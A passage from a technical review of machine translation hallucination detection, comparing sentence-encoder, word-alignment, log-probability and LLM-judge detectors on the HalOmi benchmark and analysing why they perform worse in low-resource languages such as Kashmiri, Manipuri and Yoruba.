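| LaBSE | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

On hallucinations alone, log-probability's score was 0.18 lower for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones, and LaBSE's was 0.23 lower. Most of log-probability's drop did not show in the joint score because log-probability is barely better than chance at finding omissions in either group of languages (0.54 and 0.53), which lowered its joint score for high-resource languages.

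Log-probability uses no outside encoder, so a weak encoder cannot explain its loss. This weakens the simplest explanation of the drop. Hallucinations may be harder to tell apart from other errors when the translations are poor. But log-probability isn't a clean control, because NLLB-200 also had less training text in these languages and its confidence may be a poorer guide there. Dale and colleagues conclude that internal methods work best in low-resource settings. For hallucinations, internal methods beat LaBSE by 0.04 to 0.05, but BLASER-QE, an external method, beats them by 0.08 or more.

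Huang and colleagues' figures for the older detectors seem to be mislabelled in some of the remaining low-resource directions. For English to Manipuri, they give LaBSE 0.80 on hallucinations and 0.82 on omissions, but HalOmi's joint score for that direction is 0.58. For English to Yoruba, they give 0.56 and 0.65, but HalOmi's joint score is 0.82. The numbers fit HalOmi much better if three rows were mixed up. LaBSE's score for hallucinations would then be 0.80 from English to Yoruba and 0.56 in both Manipuri directions. OTTAWA, which relies on LaBSE's embeddings, scored 0.80 from English to Yoruba but only 0.59 from English to Manipuri, which supports this reading. Reordering the rows would not affect the means.

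The German–English result also held for the new translations, with LaBSE scoring 0.95 and log-probability 0.90 on hallucinations from German to English. The attention-based detector did worse than before, scoring 0.65 on German to English and averaging 0.53 across all 18 directions. Dale and colleagues had reproduced its earlier results on the old data, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the drop.

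### Why BLASER-QE lost least

BLASER-QE starts, like LaBSE, from one vector for the source and one for the translation. The vectors come from SONAR, a Meta encoder that handles text in 200 languages. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which introduced the detector, describes a small neural network that takes four groups of numbers:

[ u ; v ; u ⊙ v ; |u − v| ]

Here u and v are the two embeddings, scaled to length 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry, and the last group holds the absolute differences between entries. In the earlier cosine similarity example, the source was (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the unrelated output was (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their products are (0, 0.36, 0) and their absolute differences are (0.8, 0, 0.8).

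The products add up to the cosine similarity, 0.36, so each entry's product has equal weight. The network can learn that a mismatch matters more in some entries than in others, because it was trained on examples that people rated for how well the translation preserves the meaning. On their five-point scale, 3 allows unimportant details to differ and 4 means the sentences are paraphrases. The training set had 123,616 rated items in 62 languages, including 86,776 text translations.

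Training on human ratings helped on text. On held-out translations, BLASER-QE's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings, compared with 0.49 for a score based on plain SONAR cosines. The cosine score had the advantage of using a human reference, since it averaged the translation's similarity to the source with its similarity to that reference. But on one set of speech translations, the cosine score did better (0.47 against 0.38).

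BLASER-QE differs from LaBSE in two ways. Its encoder covers more languages, and it learned from human ratings which mismatches matter. HalOmi doesn't show which difference explains BLASER-QE's better results in Kashmiri and Manipuri, because Dale and colleagues did not test plain SONAR cosines. BLASER-QE also had some advantage on HalOmi because its ratings for text came from evaluations in the NLLB project, which also produced the model used for HalOmi's translations. Its lead might be smaller on another system's errors.

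The lead disappeared between Spanish and Yoruba, a pair for which NLLB-200 had no direct translations in its training data. BLASER-QE scored 0.61 in one direction and 0.70 in the other on hallucinations and omissions together, and no other detector exceeded 0.70 in either direction. The SONAR encoder covers both languages, and BLASER-QE worked well between Yoruba and English, so a lack of Yoruba coverage can't fully explain the result.

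### Matching word by word

OTTAWA keeps LaBSE but compares individual words instead of whole sentences. Huang and colleagues take LaBSE's vector for each word and calculate the cosine distance between every source word and every output word. They then look for the cheapest way to match them, using a method called optimal transport. Each output word has an equal amount of weight to hand out to the source words, and the program minimises

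Σ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between source word i and output word j, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that passes between them.

A standard aligner has to match every word to something, even when the translation is unrelated to the source. OTTAWA adds an artificial source word meaning "no match". It lies at the same distance from every output word, normally the median of all the distances in the sentence pair, and can take any amount of weight. Suppose the output contains the word "staff", which has no basis in the source, and its distances to the source words for "rooms", "windows" and "view" are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. If the median is 0.60, "no match" is the closest option. A standard aligner would probably match "staff" to "rooms".

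The program repeats this from source to output and keeps only the matches found in both runs. The hallucination score combines the share of unmatched words with the share of weight assigned to "no match". A separate score for omissions uses the run in the other direction. In high-resource languages, the two scores usually distinguished hallucinations from omissions, which a single LaBSE cosine could not do.

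With the same LaBSE embeddings, OTTAWA beat standard optimal transport by 0.91 to 0.81 on hallucinations in high-resource languages and by 0.67 to 0.60 in low-resource ones. The "no match" option clearly improves word alignment as a detector, but in low-resource languages OTTAWA barely beats LaBSE's ordinary sentence cosine, which scored 0.66. LaBSE's weakness in Kashmiri and Manipuri therefore probably doesn't come from compressing a whole sentence into one vector. If LaBSE represents a language's words poorly, the distances between them carry little information, and matching the words one by one can't restore it. Replacing LaBSE with multilingual BERT, a general language model without LaBSE's training on translation pairs, lowered OTTAWA's low-resource score to 0.56.

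Word matching was more useful for detecting omissions. OTTAWA reached 0.76 in low-resource languages, against 0.73 for source-side ALTI and 0.67 for both LaBSE and BLASER-QE. Huang and colleagues note that many of HalOmi's omissions are translations that stop early. OTTAWA scored 0.59 at finding the exact hallucinated words in low-resource languages, compared with 0.69 for ALTI.

### How much of the drop comes from the language

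Each direction has so few translations that its score is imprecise. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.67 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 if a direction had 50 flawed and 100 sound translations, and about 0.14 if only 20 were flawed. The gap between English to Yoruba (0.82) and Yoruba to English (0.67) is only a little larger than chance could produce. Averaging over six directions reduces the margin to roughly 0.04, so LaBSE's fall from 0.83 to 0.67 is too large to be sampling noise.

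The choice of translations may have exaggerated the drop. LaBSE, LASER, XNLI, COMET-QE, ALTI and log-probability all helped to pick candidates, but BLASER-QE did not. Picking the translations with the worst LaBSE scores brings in some good ones that LaBSE scores too low. This happens more in languages where LaBSE is weaker, so the selection should hurt it most in Kashmiri and Manipuri. In the German–English study, the bias went in the opposite direction because other detectors had picked the translations. The random part of the sample would be a fairer test, but it has only 40 pairs in each direction from a low-resource language into English, so the scores would be very rough.

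A more serious problem is that the text changes along with the language. The high-resource directions all mix FLORES sentences with Wikipedia comments, and so do the three directions from English into Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The three reverse directions and the two between Spanish and Yoruba contain only FLORES sentences. Averaging HalOmi's joint scores separately by direction helps separate the effect of the language from that of the text.

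| Detector | English to high-resource | English to low-resource | High-resource to English | Low-resource to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER-QE | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| LaBSE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| XNLI | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| LASER | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Log-probability | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The first two columns make the fairer comparison because both use English source sentences from the same two collections, and comments make up 44% to 49% of the pairs in every direction. LaBSE still drops by 0.13, so the change of language matters even when the type of source text stays the same.

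LaBSE drops by 0.20 on translations from low-resource languages into English, but those directions also lack the comments, which may itself have made detection harder. The comments produced some glaring errors, such as a fragment of a timestamp that became a Spanish sentence about a social security bill, with a LaBSE similarity of 0.09. Clean FLORES sentences probably produce fewer errors of this sort. LaBSE's worst results came from directions with clean sources, so noisy web text can't explain them, though subtler errors may partly do so.

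### Natural and induced errors

Hallucinations are rare, so researchers often provoke them by disturbing the translation model. Dale and colleagues checked whether this gives a reliable test of detectors. They multiplied the output of NLLB-200's cross-attention layers by 0.3, which weakens the influence of the source sentence while leaving the text fluent. Annotators then labelled the new translations under the same rules. The table gives mean scores for hallucinations over all the directions.

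| Detector | Natural errors | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Log-probability fell from first place to fourth, and ALTI rose from fifth to first. The disturbance almost guarantees this change, because Dale and colleagues reduced how much the output depends on the source, which is what ALTI estimates. They also chose the factor of 0.3 so that the average log-probability matched that of human reference translations, which removes much of the signal log-probability relies on. A researcher with only the induced errors would have concluded that LaBSE beats log-probability by 0.10, but on natural errors LaBSE was 0.01 behind.

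The mix of errors explains only part of the change. Dale and colleagues repeated the test on subsets with equal numbers of each error type, text source and direction. LaBSE and log-probability both scored 0.81 on natural errors in these subsets, and LaBSE scored 0.83 on induced errors, compared with 0.76 for log-probability.

*Fact over Fiction* (2026) detects hallucinations in Sinhala-to-English translation by combining log-probability and LaBSE with a classifier trained on 45,000 synthetic examples. LaBSE improved ranking only slightly. The paper warns that weights and thresholds tuned on balanced synthetic data do not transfer to real translations, where hallucinations are much rarer, and calls for human labels on natural errors.

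### Results since 2023

Later work has improved the high-resource scores more than the low-resource ones. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) put seven detectors on a common scale and combined them. On hallucinations in HalOmi's ten high-resource directions, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.888 for LaBSE alone. When set to catch 90% of hallucinations, it wrongly flagged 28.9% of the other translations, compared with 35.0% for LaBSE. Log-probability alone also wrongly flagged 28.9%, despite its lower AUROC of 0.867, so at that detection rate the combination had no advantage over a score that the translation model already produces. They did not test the low-resource directions.

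*Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024), which tested LLM judges on the same data, treats BLASER-QE as the state of the art. So does *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses it with a fixed threshold to collect hallucinated translations as negative training examples. Any systematic mistakes that BLASER-QE makes in a language would carry over into that training data. BLASER-QE's mean of 0.79 for hallucinations in low-resource languages is still the highest among the embedding-based detectors in these studies.

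Partial errors are also a weak point for other automatic scores. *M^2PO* (2025), a study of how to train translation models, used HalOmi to test how consistently two learned quality metrics and a model's log-probability track the faithfulness of a translation. It calls the range from 30 to 80 on its faithfulness scale a "Zone of Uncertainty", where partial errors are common.

Better encoders and much larger datasets now exist. Janeiro and colleagues report that their successor to SONAR makes half as many errors as the best earlier encoders when finding translations across the 200 languages of FLORES, so it is an obvious candidate for a new test on Kashmiri and Manipuri. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) released 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the hallucinated passages. With 8,000 to 10,000 examples per pair, the dataset is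 large enough to measure differences between detectors that remain uncertain with HalOmi's samples of fewer than 200.

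## What sentence encoders capture in languages with little training data

Researchers can test an encoder without hallucinated examples by checking whether it places a sentence near its true translation. If it doesn't, faithful translations get high discrepancy scores, and a detector that uses the encoder will have trouble separating them from hallucinations. LaBSE fails this test on most Manipuri sentences and many Kashmiri ones, which supports the view that the encoder caused much of the drop in detection performance on HalOmi. Newer encoders match nearly all of these sentences to their translations, but they still confuse the translations with near-copies more often than they do in German or Hindi.

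### Which languages the encoders cover

LaBSE was trained on Yoruba, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but not on Kashmiri or Manipuri. Feng and colleagues capped the training data at 100 million translation pairs per language, and many languages had far fewer.

Each LASER3 encoder handles one language or a group of languages. The first set, from Heffernan and colleagues, covered 12 languages that the original LASER handled badly, including Urdu, and 50 African languages, including Yoruba. It did not cover Kashmiri or Manipuri, though later LASER3 encoders cover more languages. SONAR's 200 languages include all four of these languages, with Kashmiri in both the Arabic and Devanagari scripts.

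Whether a language was in an encoder's training data is a poor guide to how well the encoder represents it. LaBSE's training data included Wolof, yet in Heffernan and colleagues' test it matched 26% of Wolof sentences to the wrong English sentence. It mismatched at most 0.3% of sentences in Northern Sotho and Rundi, which it was not trained on. Feng and colleagues tested LaBSE on about 30 languages absent from its training data, and it found the right translation 60.5% of the time on average. Accuracy was below 25% for seven of the languages and above 75% for nearly a third. Feng and colleagues suggest that the languages with higher accuracy have close relatives in the training data, and that errors in automatic language detection may have let some text in the supposedly absent languages into the training set.

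### Finding a translation among near-copies

The standard test, xsim, embeds a sentence and a list of English candidates, then picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the sentence. It counts an error if that candidate isn't the true translation. The candidates usually come from FLORES, which also supplied many of HalOmi's source sentences. The FLORES test set has 1,012 sentences, so random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

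The Portuguese version of one of these sentences reports that an airliner hit a wall at Mashhad airport and seventeen people died. Suppose its cosine similarity to the correct English translation is 0.90, and the next best candidate, a sentence about another accident, has 0.55. The encoder easily ranks the correct translation first, because almost none of the other candidates are about plane crashes.

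*xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) made the test harder by adding altered copies of the English sentences. For the Mashhad sentence, one copy might change the number of deaths to nineteen, another might change the city, and a third might say that the crash did not happen. If their cosines were 0.89, 0.84 and 0.91 (invented figures), the third copy would score higher than the true translation and the encoder would fail. Janeiro and colleagues report that SONAR did match this sentence to a negated copy, even though the copy contained the ungrammatical phrase "did not saw".

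Chen and colleagues made the copies using simple rules that replaced names with random ones, changed numbers and dates, swapped adjectives for their opposites, added or removed negations, and turned words like "may" into "will". For the 997 sentences in the FLORES development set, this produced 43,089 copies, about 43 per sentence. Nearly 88% of them have a changed name, so the test is much more thorough on names than on numbers or negation. The rules apply only to English.

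xsim++, the harder test, is better than xsim at predicting which encoder will collect useful translations. Chen and colleagues used different encoders to gather training data for ten low-resource languages, then trained a translation system on each collection. In 550 comparisons between pairs of encoders, the encoder with the better xsim++ score led to the better translation system 72% of the time. The figure for xsim was only 35%, probably because many encoders had nearly perfect xsim scores and tied.

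Neither xsim nor xsim++ measures hallucination detection directly. A fully detached translation resembles the unrelated candidates in xsim. The altered copies in xsim++ resemble translations with wrong names and dates, which HalOmi's annotators did not count as hallucinations. Both tests also compare candidates for one sentence at a time, whereas a detector has to compare scores across sentences. An encoder can therefore have a very low search error and still give overlapping scores to hallucinations and other translations, as LASER did in German.

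### Error rates in German, Hindi and six harder cases

The table gives error rates on FLORES from Janeiro and colleagues. OmniSONAR is their successor to SONAR.

| Language | LaBSE, xsim | LaBSE, xsim++ | SONAR, xsim++ | OmniSONAR, xsim++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Hindi | 0.0% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Urdu | 0.1% | 17.8% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Bengali | 0.0% | 19.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
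| Yoruba | 13.1% | 71.2% | 22.7% | 16.8% |
| Kashmiri, Arabic script | 34.9% | 90.6% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Kashmiri, Devanagari | 56.7% | 94.4% | 35.0% | 22.9% |
| Manipuri | 90.0% | 99.8% | 19.1% | 12.6% |

With LaBSE, only two of the 1,012 Manipuri sentences were closest to their true translation when the altered copies were included. LaBSE's results for Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are much closer to its results for German. All three have less translated text than German, but LaBSE finds nearly all their translations when the altered copies are left out, so it is a reasonable starting point for detectors in these languages.

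The figures may also explain why LaBSE did better from English to Kashmiri than from English to Manipuri in HalOmi. LaBSE finds 43% to 65% of Kashmiri translations, depending on the script, but only 10% of Manipuri ones. Kashmiri is related to Hindi and Urdu, which probably helps. But the figures don't explain why LaBSE did badly from Kashmiri to English.

LaBSE was trained on Yoruba and finds 87% of translations on the plain test, but only 29% on the harder one. This suggests that its Yoruba vectors often capture a sentence's topic but not its details. Such an encoder might detect a translation about the wrong topic but miss a wrong name.

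*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) gives averages for the 98 languages that LaBSE, LASER3 and SONAR all cover, and for all 200 languages in FLORES. The averages for the remaining 102 languages can be calculated from these.

| Encoder | Shared languages, xsim | Shared languages, xsim++ | Other languages, xsim | Other languages, xsim++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 1.5% | 15.4% | about 20% | about 56% |
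| LASER3 | 1.1% | 27.5% | about 9% | about 45% |
| SONAR | 0.1% | 9.3% | about 3% | about 21% |

LaBSE does worst on the other languages, most of which it was never trained on. On the shared languages, LASER3 is slightly better than LaBSE on the plain test but makes nearly twice as many errors on the harder test. An encoder can therefore place translations close together and still be insensitive to details, even in languages it covers.

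This sensitivity depends heavily on the training method. Janeiro and colleagues built their method in steps and tested each version on 200 languages. Training only to rank true translations above other sentences gave error rates of 0.7% on xsim and 16.2% on xsim++. Adding a decoder that has to write out the translation from the vector alone cut the xsim++ error to 9.0%, and adding near-copies to the training data cut it to 7.1%. The xsim error stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% throughout, so xsim alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

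### Newer encoders on other kinds of text

FLORES consists of clean, professionally translated sentences, mostly in languages that the newer encoders were trained on. Janeiro and colleagues also ran xsim on less familiar material. BOUQuET covers several subjects in 177 languages, about 40% of which are not among SONAR's 200. AfroLingu-MT covers 38 low-resource African languages, and the Bible test uses verses from the Gospel of John in 1,560 languages. Multilingual E5 (mE5) is a general-purpose encoder.

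| Encoder | FLORES | BOUQuET | AfroLingu-MT | Bible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 10.2% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 80.3% |
| mE5 | 7.5% | 31.8% | 29.9% | 72.4% |
| SONAR | 1.4% | 32.2% | 33.4% | 68.7% |
| OmniSONAR | 0.7% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 3.9% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the languages and the number of candidates differ, but SONAR's 1.4% error rate on FLORES is clearly a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. OmniSONAR's 3.9% on the Bible test needs similar caution because its training data included the other books of the Bible. The test therefore used a familiar kind of text, although the languages were new to this type of encoder. On AfroLingu-MT, OmniSONAR gets more than one sentence in five wrong. If an encoder's training data for a language is mainly scripture, a news article in that language may be much harder than these Bible results suggest.

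OmniSONAR is still a clear improvement on older encoders. Across the languages of FLORES, its xsim++ error is 6.1%, compared with 15.3% for SONAR and 36.3% for LaBSE. The smallest version that Janeiro and colleagues made has 39 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and its error is 16.4%, close to SONAR's.

Training on altered numbers seems to have given OmniSONAR a new weakness. A Portuguese sentence in FLORES mentions 15 cm of rain, which the English version converts to 6 inches. OmniSONAR rated a false English version with "15 inches" a better match than the correct one. Janeiro and colleagues think the training taught the model to match digits and give too little weight to units. A detector that used OmniSONAR could miss this kind of error and give a worse score to a correct conversion.

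High scores on general embedding benchmarks don't guarantee good cross-lingual search. MTEB, a widely used benchmark, includes classifying texts, judging sentence similarity and recognising related pairs. On a selection of its sentence-level tasks, the general-purpose encoders Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and EmbeddingGemma averaged 75.3 and 77.1, ahead of OmniSONAR's 74.1 and LaBSE's 66.8. But their xsim++ error rates across the FLORES languages were 71.1% and 61.0%, far higher than LaBSE's. They might be useful when the source and output are in the same well-covered language, but their MTEB scores would be misleading for checking translations from Yoruba or Manipuri.

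### Few translated pairs

A lack of translated text is the best-supported explanation for poor encoders, although the amount in the language itself is only part of it. Janeiro and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict OmniSONAR's Bible search error in 1,420 newly added languages, then shuffled one characteristic at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the number of training examples in the language added 6.9 points to the typical prediction error, more than any other characteristic. The average number of pieces into which the encoder splits a sentence came second, at 5.1 points, and the number of examples in related languages third, at 4.5. These are correlations, so they don't establish how adding more text would change the search error.

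Training experiments give more direct evidence about related languages. Janeiro and colleagues trained encoders on larger and larger groups of languages and tested them on languages outside those groups. When they added languages in order of how much text was available, the error on the unseen group with the least text fell by up to 20 points, from about 60% to 40%. When the unseen languages came from different families than the training languages, the error fell by only 2 to 5 points.

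LASER3's African languages show the same pattern. Heffernan and colleagues had only 13,000 translation pairs for Akan but reached an error of 0.4%, because they trained it together with its close relative Twi, for which they had 630,000. Umbundu had 233,000 pairs and an error of 15.6%. Yoruba and Igbo each had about 520,000 pairs, but their errors were 3.7% and 0.2%, a difference that the number of pairs can't explain.

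Untranslated text can partly make up for a shortage of translations. Heffernan and colleagues first trained a Wolof encoder on translations alone and got an error of 21.1%. Also training it to guess hidden words in ordinary Wolof text reduced the error to 12.7%, and giving it the translation pairs in gradually longer portions reduced it further to 6.0%.

### Words split into rare pieces

An encoder converts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which may be whole words or only a few letters. In a language that had little influence on the vocabulary, words break into many short pieces that carry little meaning on their own, and some text may have no matching pieces. Feng and colleagues found that an older multilingual vocabulary turned 71% of Sinhala text into a symbol for "unknown", and they built a new vocabulary of about 501,000 entries for LaBSE.

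The number of pieces ranks second in the prediction model above, but a controlled experiment by Janeiro and colleagues found that splitting has a much smaller effect than this ranking might suggest. They trained versions of OmniSONAR with vocabularies from 8,000 to 512,000 entries. On a version of FLORES with extra languages, moving from 8,000 to 256,000 entries cut the average sentence from 78 pieces to 46, but the xsim++ error fell only from 14.5% to 12.8%. On the Bible test, the xsim error stayed between 4.6% and 4.8% at every vocabulary size. A high number of pieces may therefore be mostly a sign of other difficulties, such as complex word forms or a lack of related languages in the training data.

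Heffernan and colleagues got a larger relative improvement for Tigrinya, which uses the Ge'ez script. An encoder with a general vocabulary had an error of 1.7%, and one with a vocabulary made for Ge'ez had 0.9%. The two encoders also had different sets of training languages, so the vocabulary may not explain all of the improvement. Neither experiment tested LaBSE on Kashmiri or Manipuri, so the effect of splitting in those languages is still a guess.

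### Unfamiliar scripts

FLORES has the same sentences in two scripts for several languages, so comparing the two versions shows how much the script matters. The table gives Janeiro and colleagues' results for two languages of Indonesia.

| Language and script | LaBSE, xsim | SONAR, xsim++ | OmniSONAR, xsim++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banjar, Latin | 8.6% | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Banjar, Arabic | 95.4% | 42.7% | 31.1% |
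| Acehnese, Latin | 32.6% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| Acehnese, Arabic | 96.4% | 55.3% | 36.8% |

LaBSE finds more than nine in ten Banjar translations in Latin script but fewer than one in twenty in Arabic script. Its training data included plenty of Arabic, Persian and Urdu, but probably no language related to Banjar written in Arabic script. In Latin script, Banjar shares many written words with Indonesian and Malay, an overlap that disappears in Arabic script.

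Manipuri fits this explanation. Its FLORES text is in the Bengali script, and LaBSE handles Bengali well, but Manipuri is a Tibeto-Burman language and shares much less vocabulary with Bengali than Kashmiri does with Hindi or Urdu. Script had almost no influence in Janeiro and colleagues' prediction model, which seems to contradict the table. A likely reason is that most of the newly added languages use Latin script, so script could explain few of the differences between them.

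### Vectors that group by language

An encoder may also give sentences similar vectors because they are in the same language, regardless of their meaning. Duquenne and colleagues found this while choosing a training method for SONAR. When they trained the encoder only to support translation, its error rates were 1.3% on xsim and 19.6% on xsim++. When they also trained it to reproduce each sentence in its original language, it did so almost perfectly, but the error rates rose to 15.9% and 65.7%. They conclude that the model had begun to represent each language differently. They reduced the problem by cutting back this part of the training and adding a penalty for distance between the vectors of translations.

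The experiment also shows that a vector can contain details of a sentence that cosine similarity cannot use. The version with 65.7% errors could recover nearly every word of the original sentence from its vector, but it no longer stored the details in the same place across languages.

Grouping by language can cause more than a uniform shift in scores. Suppose every Yoruba vector is the sum of a part m that depends on the meaning and a part c that is the same for all Yoruba sentences. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the similarity to an English vector e is

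(m + c) · e = m · e + c · e

The last term doesn't depend on what the Yoruba sentence means, but it varies between English sentences. English sentences with a high value of c · e will look close to every Yoruba sentence. In a detector, this would make some hallucinations look faithful and some faithful translations look suspicious, so the scores of the two groups would overlap.

Heffernan and colleagues' version of xsim partly corrects for this by scoring each pair on how far its cosine stands out from those of its nearest neighbours. With this correction, LaBSE's error was 0.7% for Yoruba, 13.3% for Luganda and 13.7% for Tigrinya. With plain cosines, Janeiro and colleagues report 13.1%, 45.7% and 77.3% for the same languages. The two teams may have used slightly different copies of the model or test set, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

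The gaps suggest that LaBSE captures more of these languages than its raw cosines indicate. Dale and colleagues used raw cosines in HalOmi, so the same correction might improve detection for languages such as Yoruba, if ordinary sentences in both languages are available for comparison. It is less clear whether the correction works because it groups sentences by language. Some sentences could be close to all their neighbours for other reasons, and neither paper measured the shared part c directly.

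## One threshold for all languages, and language models as judges

The original HalOmi tests measured how well detectors rank translations, which doesn't require a threshold. Using a detector in practice does, and few languages have labelled hallucinations for choosing one. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024), Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues set thresholds on German and English and applied them to the other languages in HalOmi. Detectors that compare embeddings worked well in high-resource languages and badly in low-resource ones. A better threshold could have recovered only part of the loss. The LLM judges in the same study also did worse in low-resource languages.

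### A threshold based on 29 hallucinations

Benkirane and colleagues compared sources and translations by cosine similarity in four embedding spaces: SONAR and commercial models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They counted a translation as hallucinated even if it had only one invented word. For each encoder, they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on 301 German–English pairs. F1 combines precision P and coverage C:

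F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

It is high only when both are high. Only 29 of the 301 pairs are hallucinations, so each threshold is based on very few examples. The team then applied each one unchanged to 16 other translation directions.

The eight LLM judges needed no threshold, but each needed a prompt, which the team chose using the same 301 pairs. Depending on the prompt, the MCC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 for Cohere's Command R+ and from 0.72 to 0.81 for Meta's Llama3-70B.

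In the eight high-resource directions, Llama3-70B averaged an MCC of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for BLASER-QE, the best detector in HalOmi's tests. Ten of the twelve new methods beat BLASER-QE, so at least two of the four embedding methods did. Plain cosine similarity between SONAR embeddings matched or beat BLASER-QE in most of these directions, even though BLASER-QE adds a trained network to the same embeddings. For translations from Arabic, Russian and Chinese into English, embeddings did better than any of the LLMs.

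The ranking changed in the eight low-resource directions, which include both directions between Spanish and Yoruba. Llama3-70B averaged 0.43 over all 16 directions, and BLASER-QE averaged 0.38. If every direction counts equally, their low-resource averages must have been about 0.23 and 0.30. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was the best LLM on these languages, but it scored only 0.03 higher than the other LLMs and was about level with BLASER-QE. Between Spanish and Yoruba, Claude Opus scored 0.28, the best embedding method 0.12 and BLASER-QE 0.11. From Yoruba to Spanish, BLASER-QE and six of the other methods performed close to chance.

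### What changed besides the language

A low MCC in Kashmiri could come from score shift or from score overlap, and the yes/no decisions look equally bad in both cases.

The direction of the mistakes suggests the threshold was at least part of the problem. In low-resource languages, SONAR and BLASER-QE let too many translations pass, while the OpenAI embeddings and one of the LLMs leaned towards flagging. Benkirane and colleagues suspect that the German–English thresholds suited the other high-resource languages but not the low-resource ones.

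However, the hallucinations were different too. Their tallies for HalOmi give the following totals:

| Translations | Pairs | Hallucinated | Share of these that were full hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, used to set thresholds | 301 | 29 (10%) | 69% |
| Other high-resource directions | 1,236 | 165 (13%) | 54% |
| Low-resource directions | 1,328 | 540 (41%) | 20% |

A threshold chosen mainly to catch complete inventions was then applied to translations that contained only a few invented words. The embeddings of these translations should lie closer to those of their sources, so many would not be flagged even if the encoder worked as well for Kashmiri as for German. The higher share of hallucinations also matters, because the threshold with the best F1 usually flags more translations when 41% are hallucinated than when 10% are.

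MCC also depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of the other translations. Its MCC would be 0.34 from English to Russian, where 5 of 146 pairs are hallucinated, and 0.54 from Manipuri to English, where 109 of 152 are. MCC is also noisy when there are few hallucinations. If a detector catches four of the five Russian hallucinations and raises three false alarms, its MCC is 0.66, and missing one more hallucination lowers it to 0.53. A difference of 0.03 in an average over such directions is therefore too small to be conclusive.

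Benkirane and colleagues also ranked the translations by severity within each direction, as HalOmi had done. A score shift can't affect these results.

| Detector | High-resource directions | English and low-resource | Spanish and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Cohere embeddings | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Mistral embeddings | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| SONAR | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
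| BLASER-QE | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

All five perform worse in low-resource languages, so their scores overlap more there. The study also gives ranking scores for the LLMs, some far below 0.5, but these aren't comparable because an LLM that picks one of four labels produces many ties, and the formula seems to count a tie as a mistake.

The SONAR row helps explain why BLASER-QE scored 0.13 higher than LaBSE on low-resource hallucinations, a question HalOmi left open. Plain SONAR cosines, which use the same encoder without the human ratings, already score 0.10 above LaBSE's 0.66, so most of BLASER-QE's lead seems to come from the encoder. The ratings helped mainly in Manipuri, where BLASER-QE scored 0.79 and 0.80 in the two directions and SONAR scored 0.69 and 0.73. In Kashmiri the two scored the same. The three commercial encoders did no better than LaBSE, so using a newer general-purpose encoder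 is not enough by itself to improve detection.

### A threshold for each language

The ranking scores can be used to estimate roughly how well a separate threshold for each language could work. If the scores of hallucinations and faithful translations follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is halfway between their averages, a detector with a ranking score of 0.88, typical of the high-resource directions, would catch about 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 20% of faithful translations. With SONAR's low-resource score of 0.76, it would catch 69% and wrongly flag 31%. With the OpenAI embeddings' score of 0.63, it would be of little use, catching 59% and wrongly flagging 41%.

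Those figures are for an ideal threshold, and finding it takes labelled examples. Benkirane and colleagues recommend tuning on more languages through cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. They had planned to do this but couldn't afford to run the commercial models that often. Without labelled hallucinations, one can still collect trusted translations in the new language and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. This keeps the false positive rate near 5% on similar text but doesn't show how many hallucinations the detector will miss.

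A fixed threshold sometimes raises few false alarms in a low-resource language. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran eight translation systems on the same 1,485 Sinhala sentences and flagged any English translation with a LaBSE similarity below 0.80. The rule flagged 25 translations (1.7%) from the small NLLB-200 model that produced HalOmi's translations, which would be a low rate even if all 25 were false alarms. It flagged 326 (22%) from the OPUS-MT system. No one labelled these translations, so the share of hallucinations the rule caught is unknown, and it may have missed many.

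### Detectors trained on artificial errors

Another remedy is to train a separate detector for the language, usually on artificial errors that researchers make by damaging correct text.

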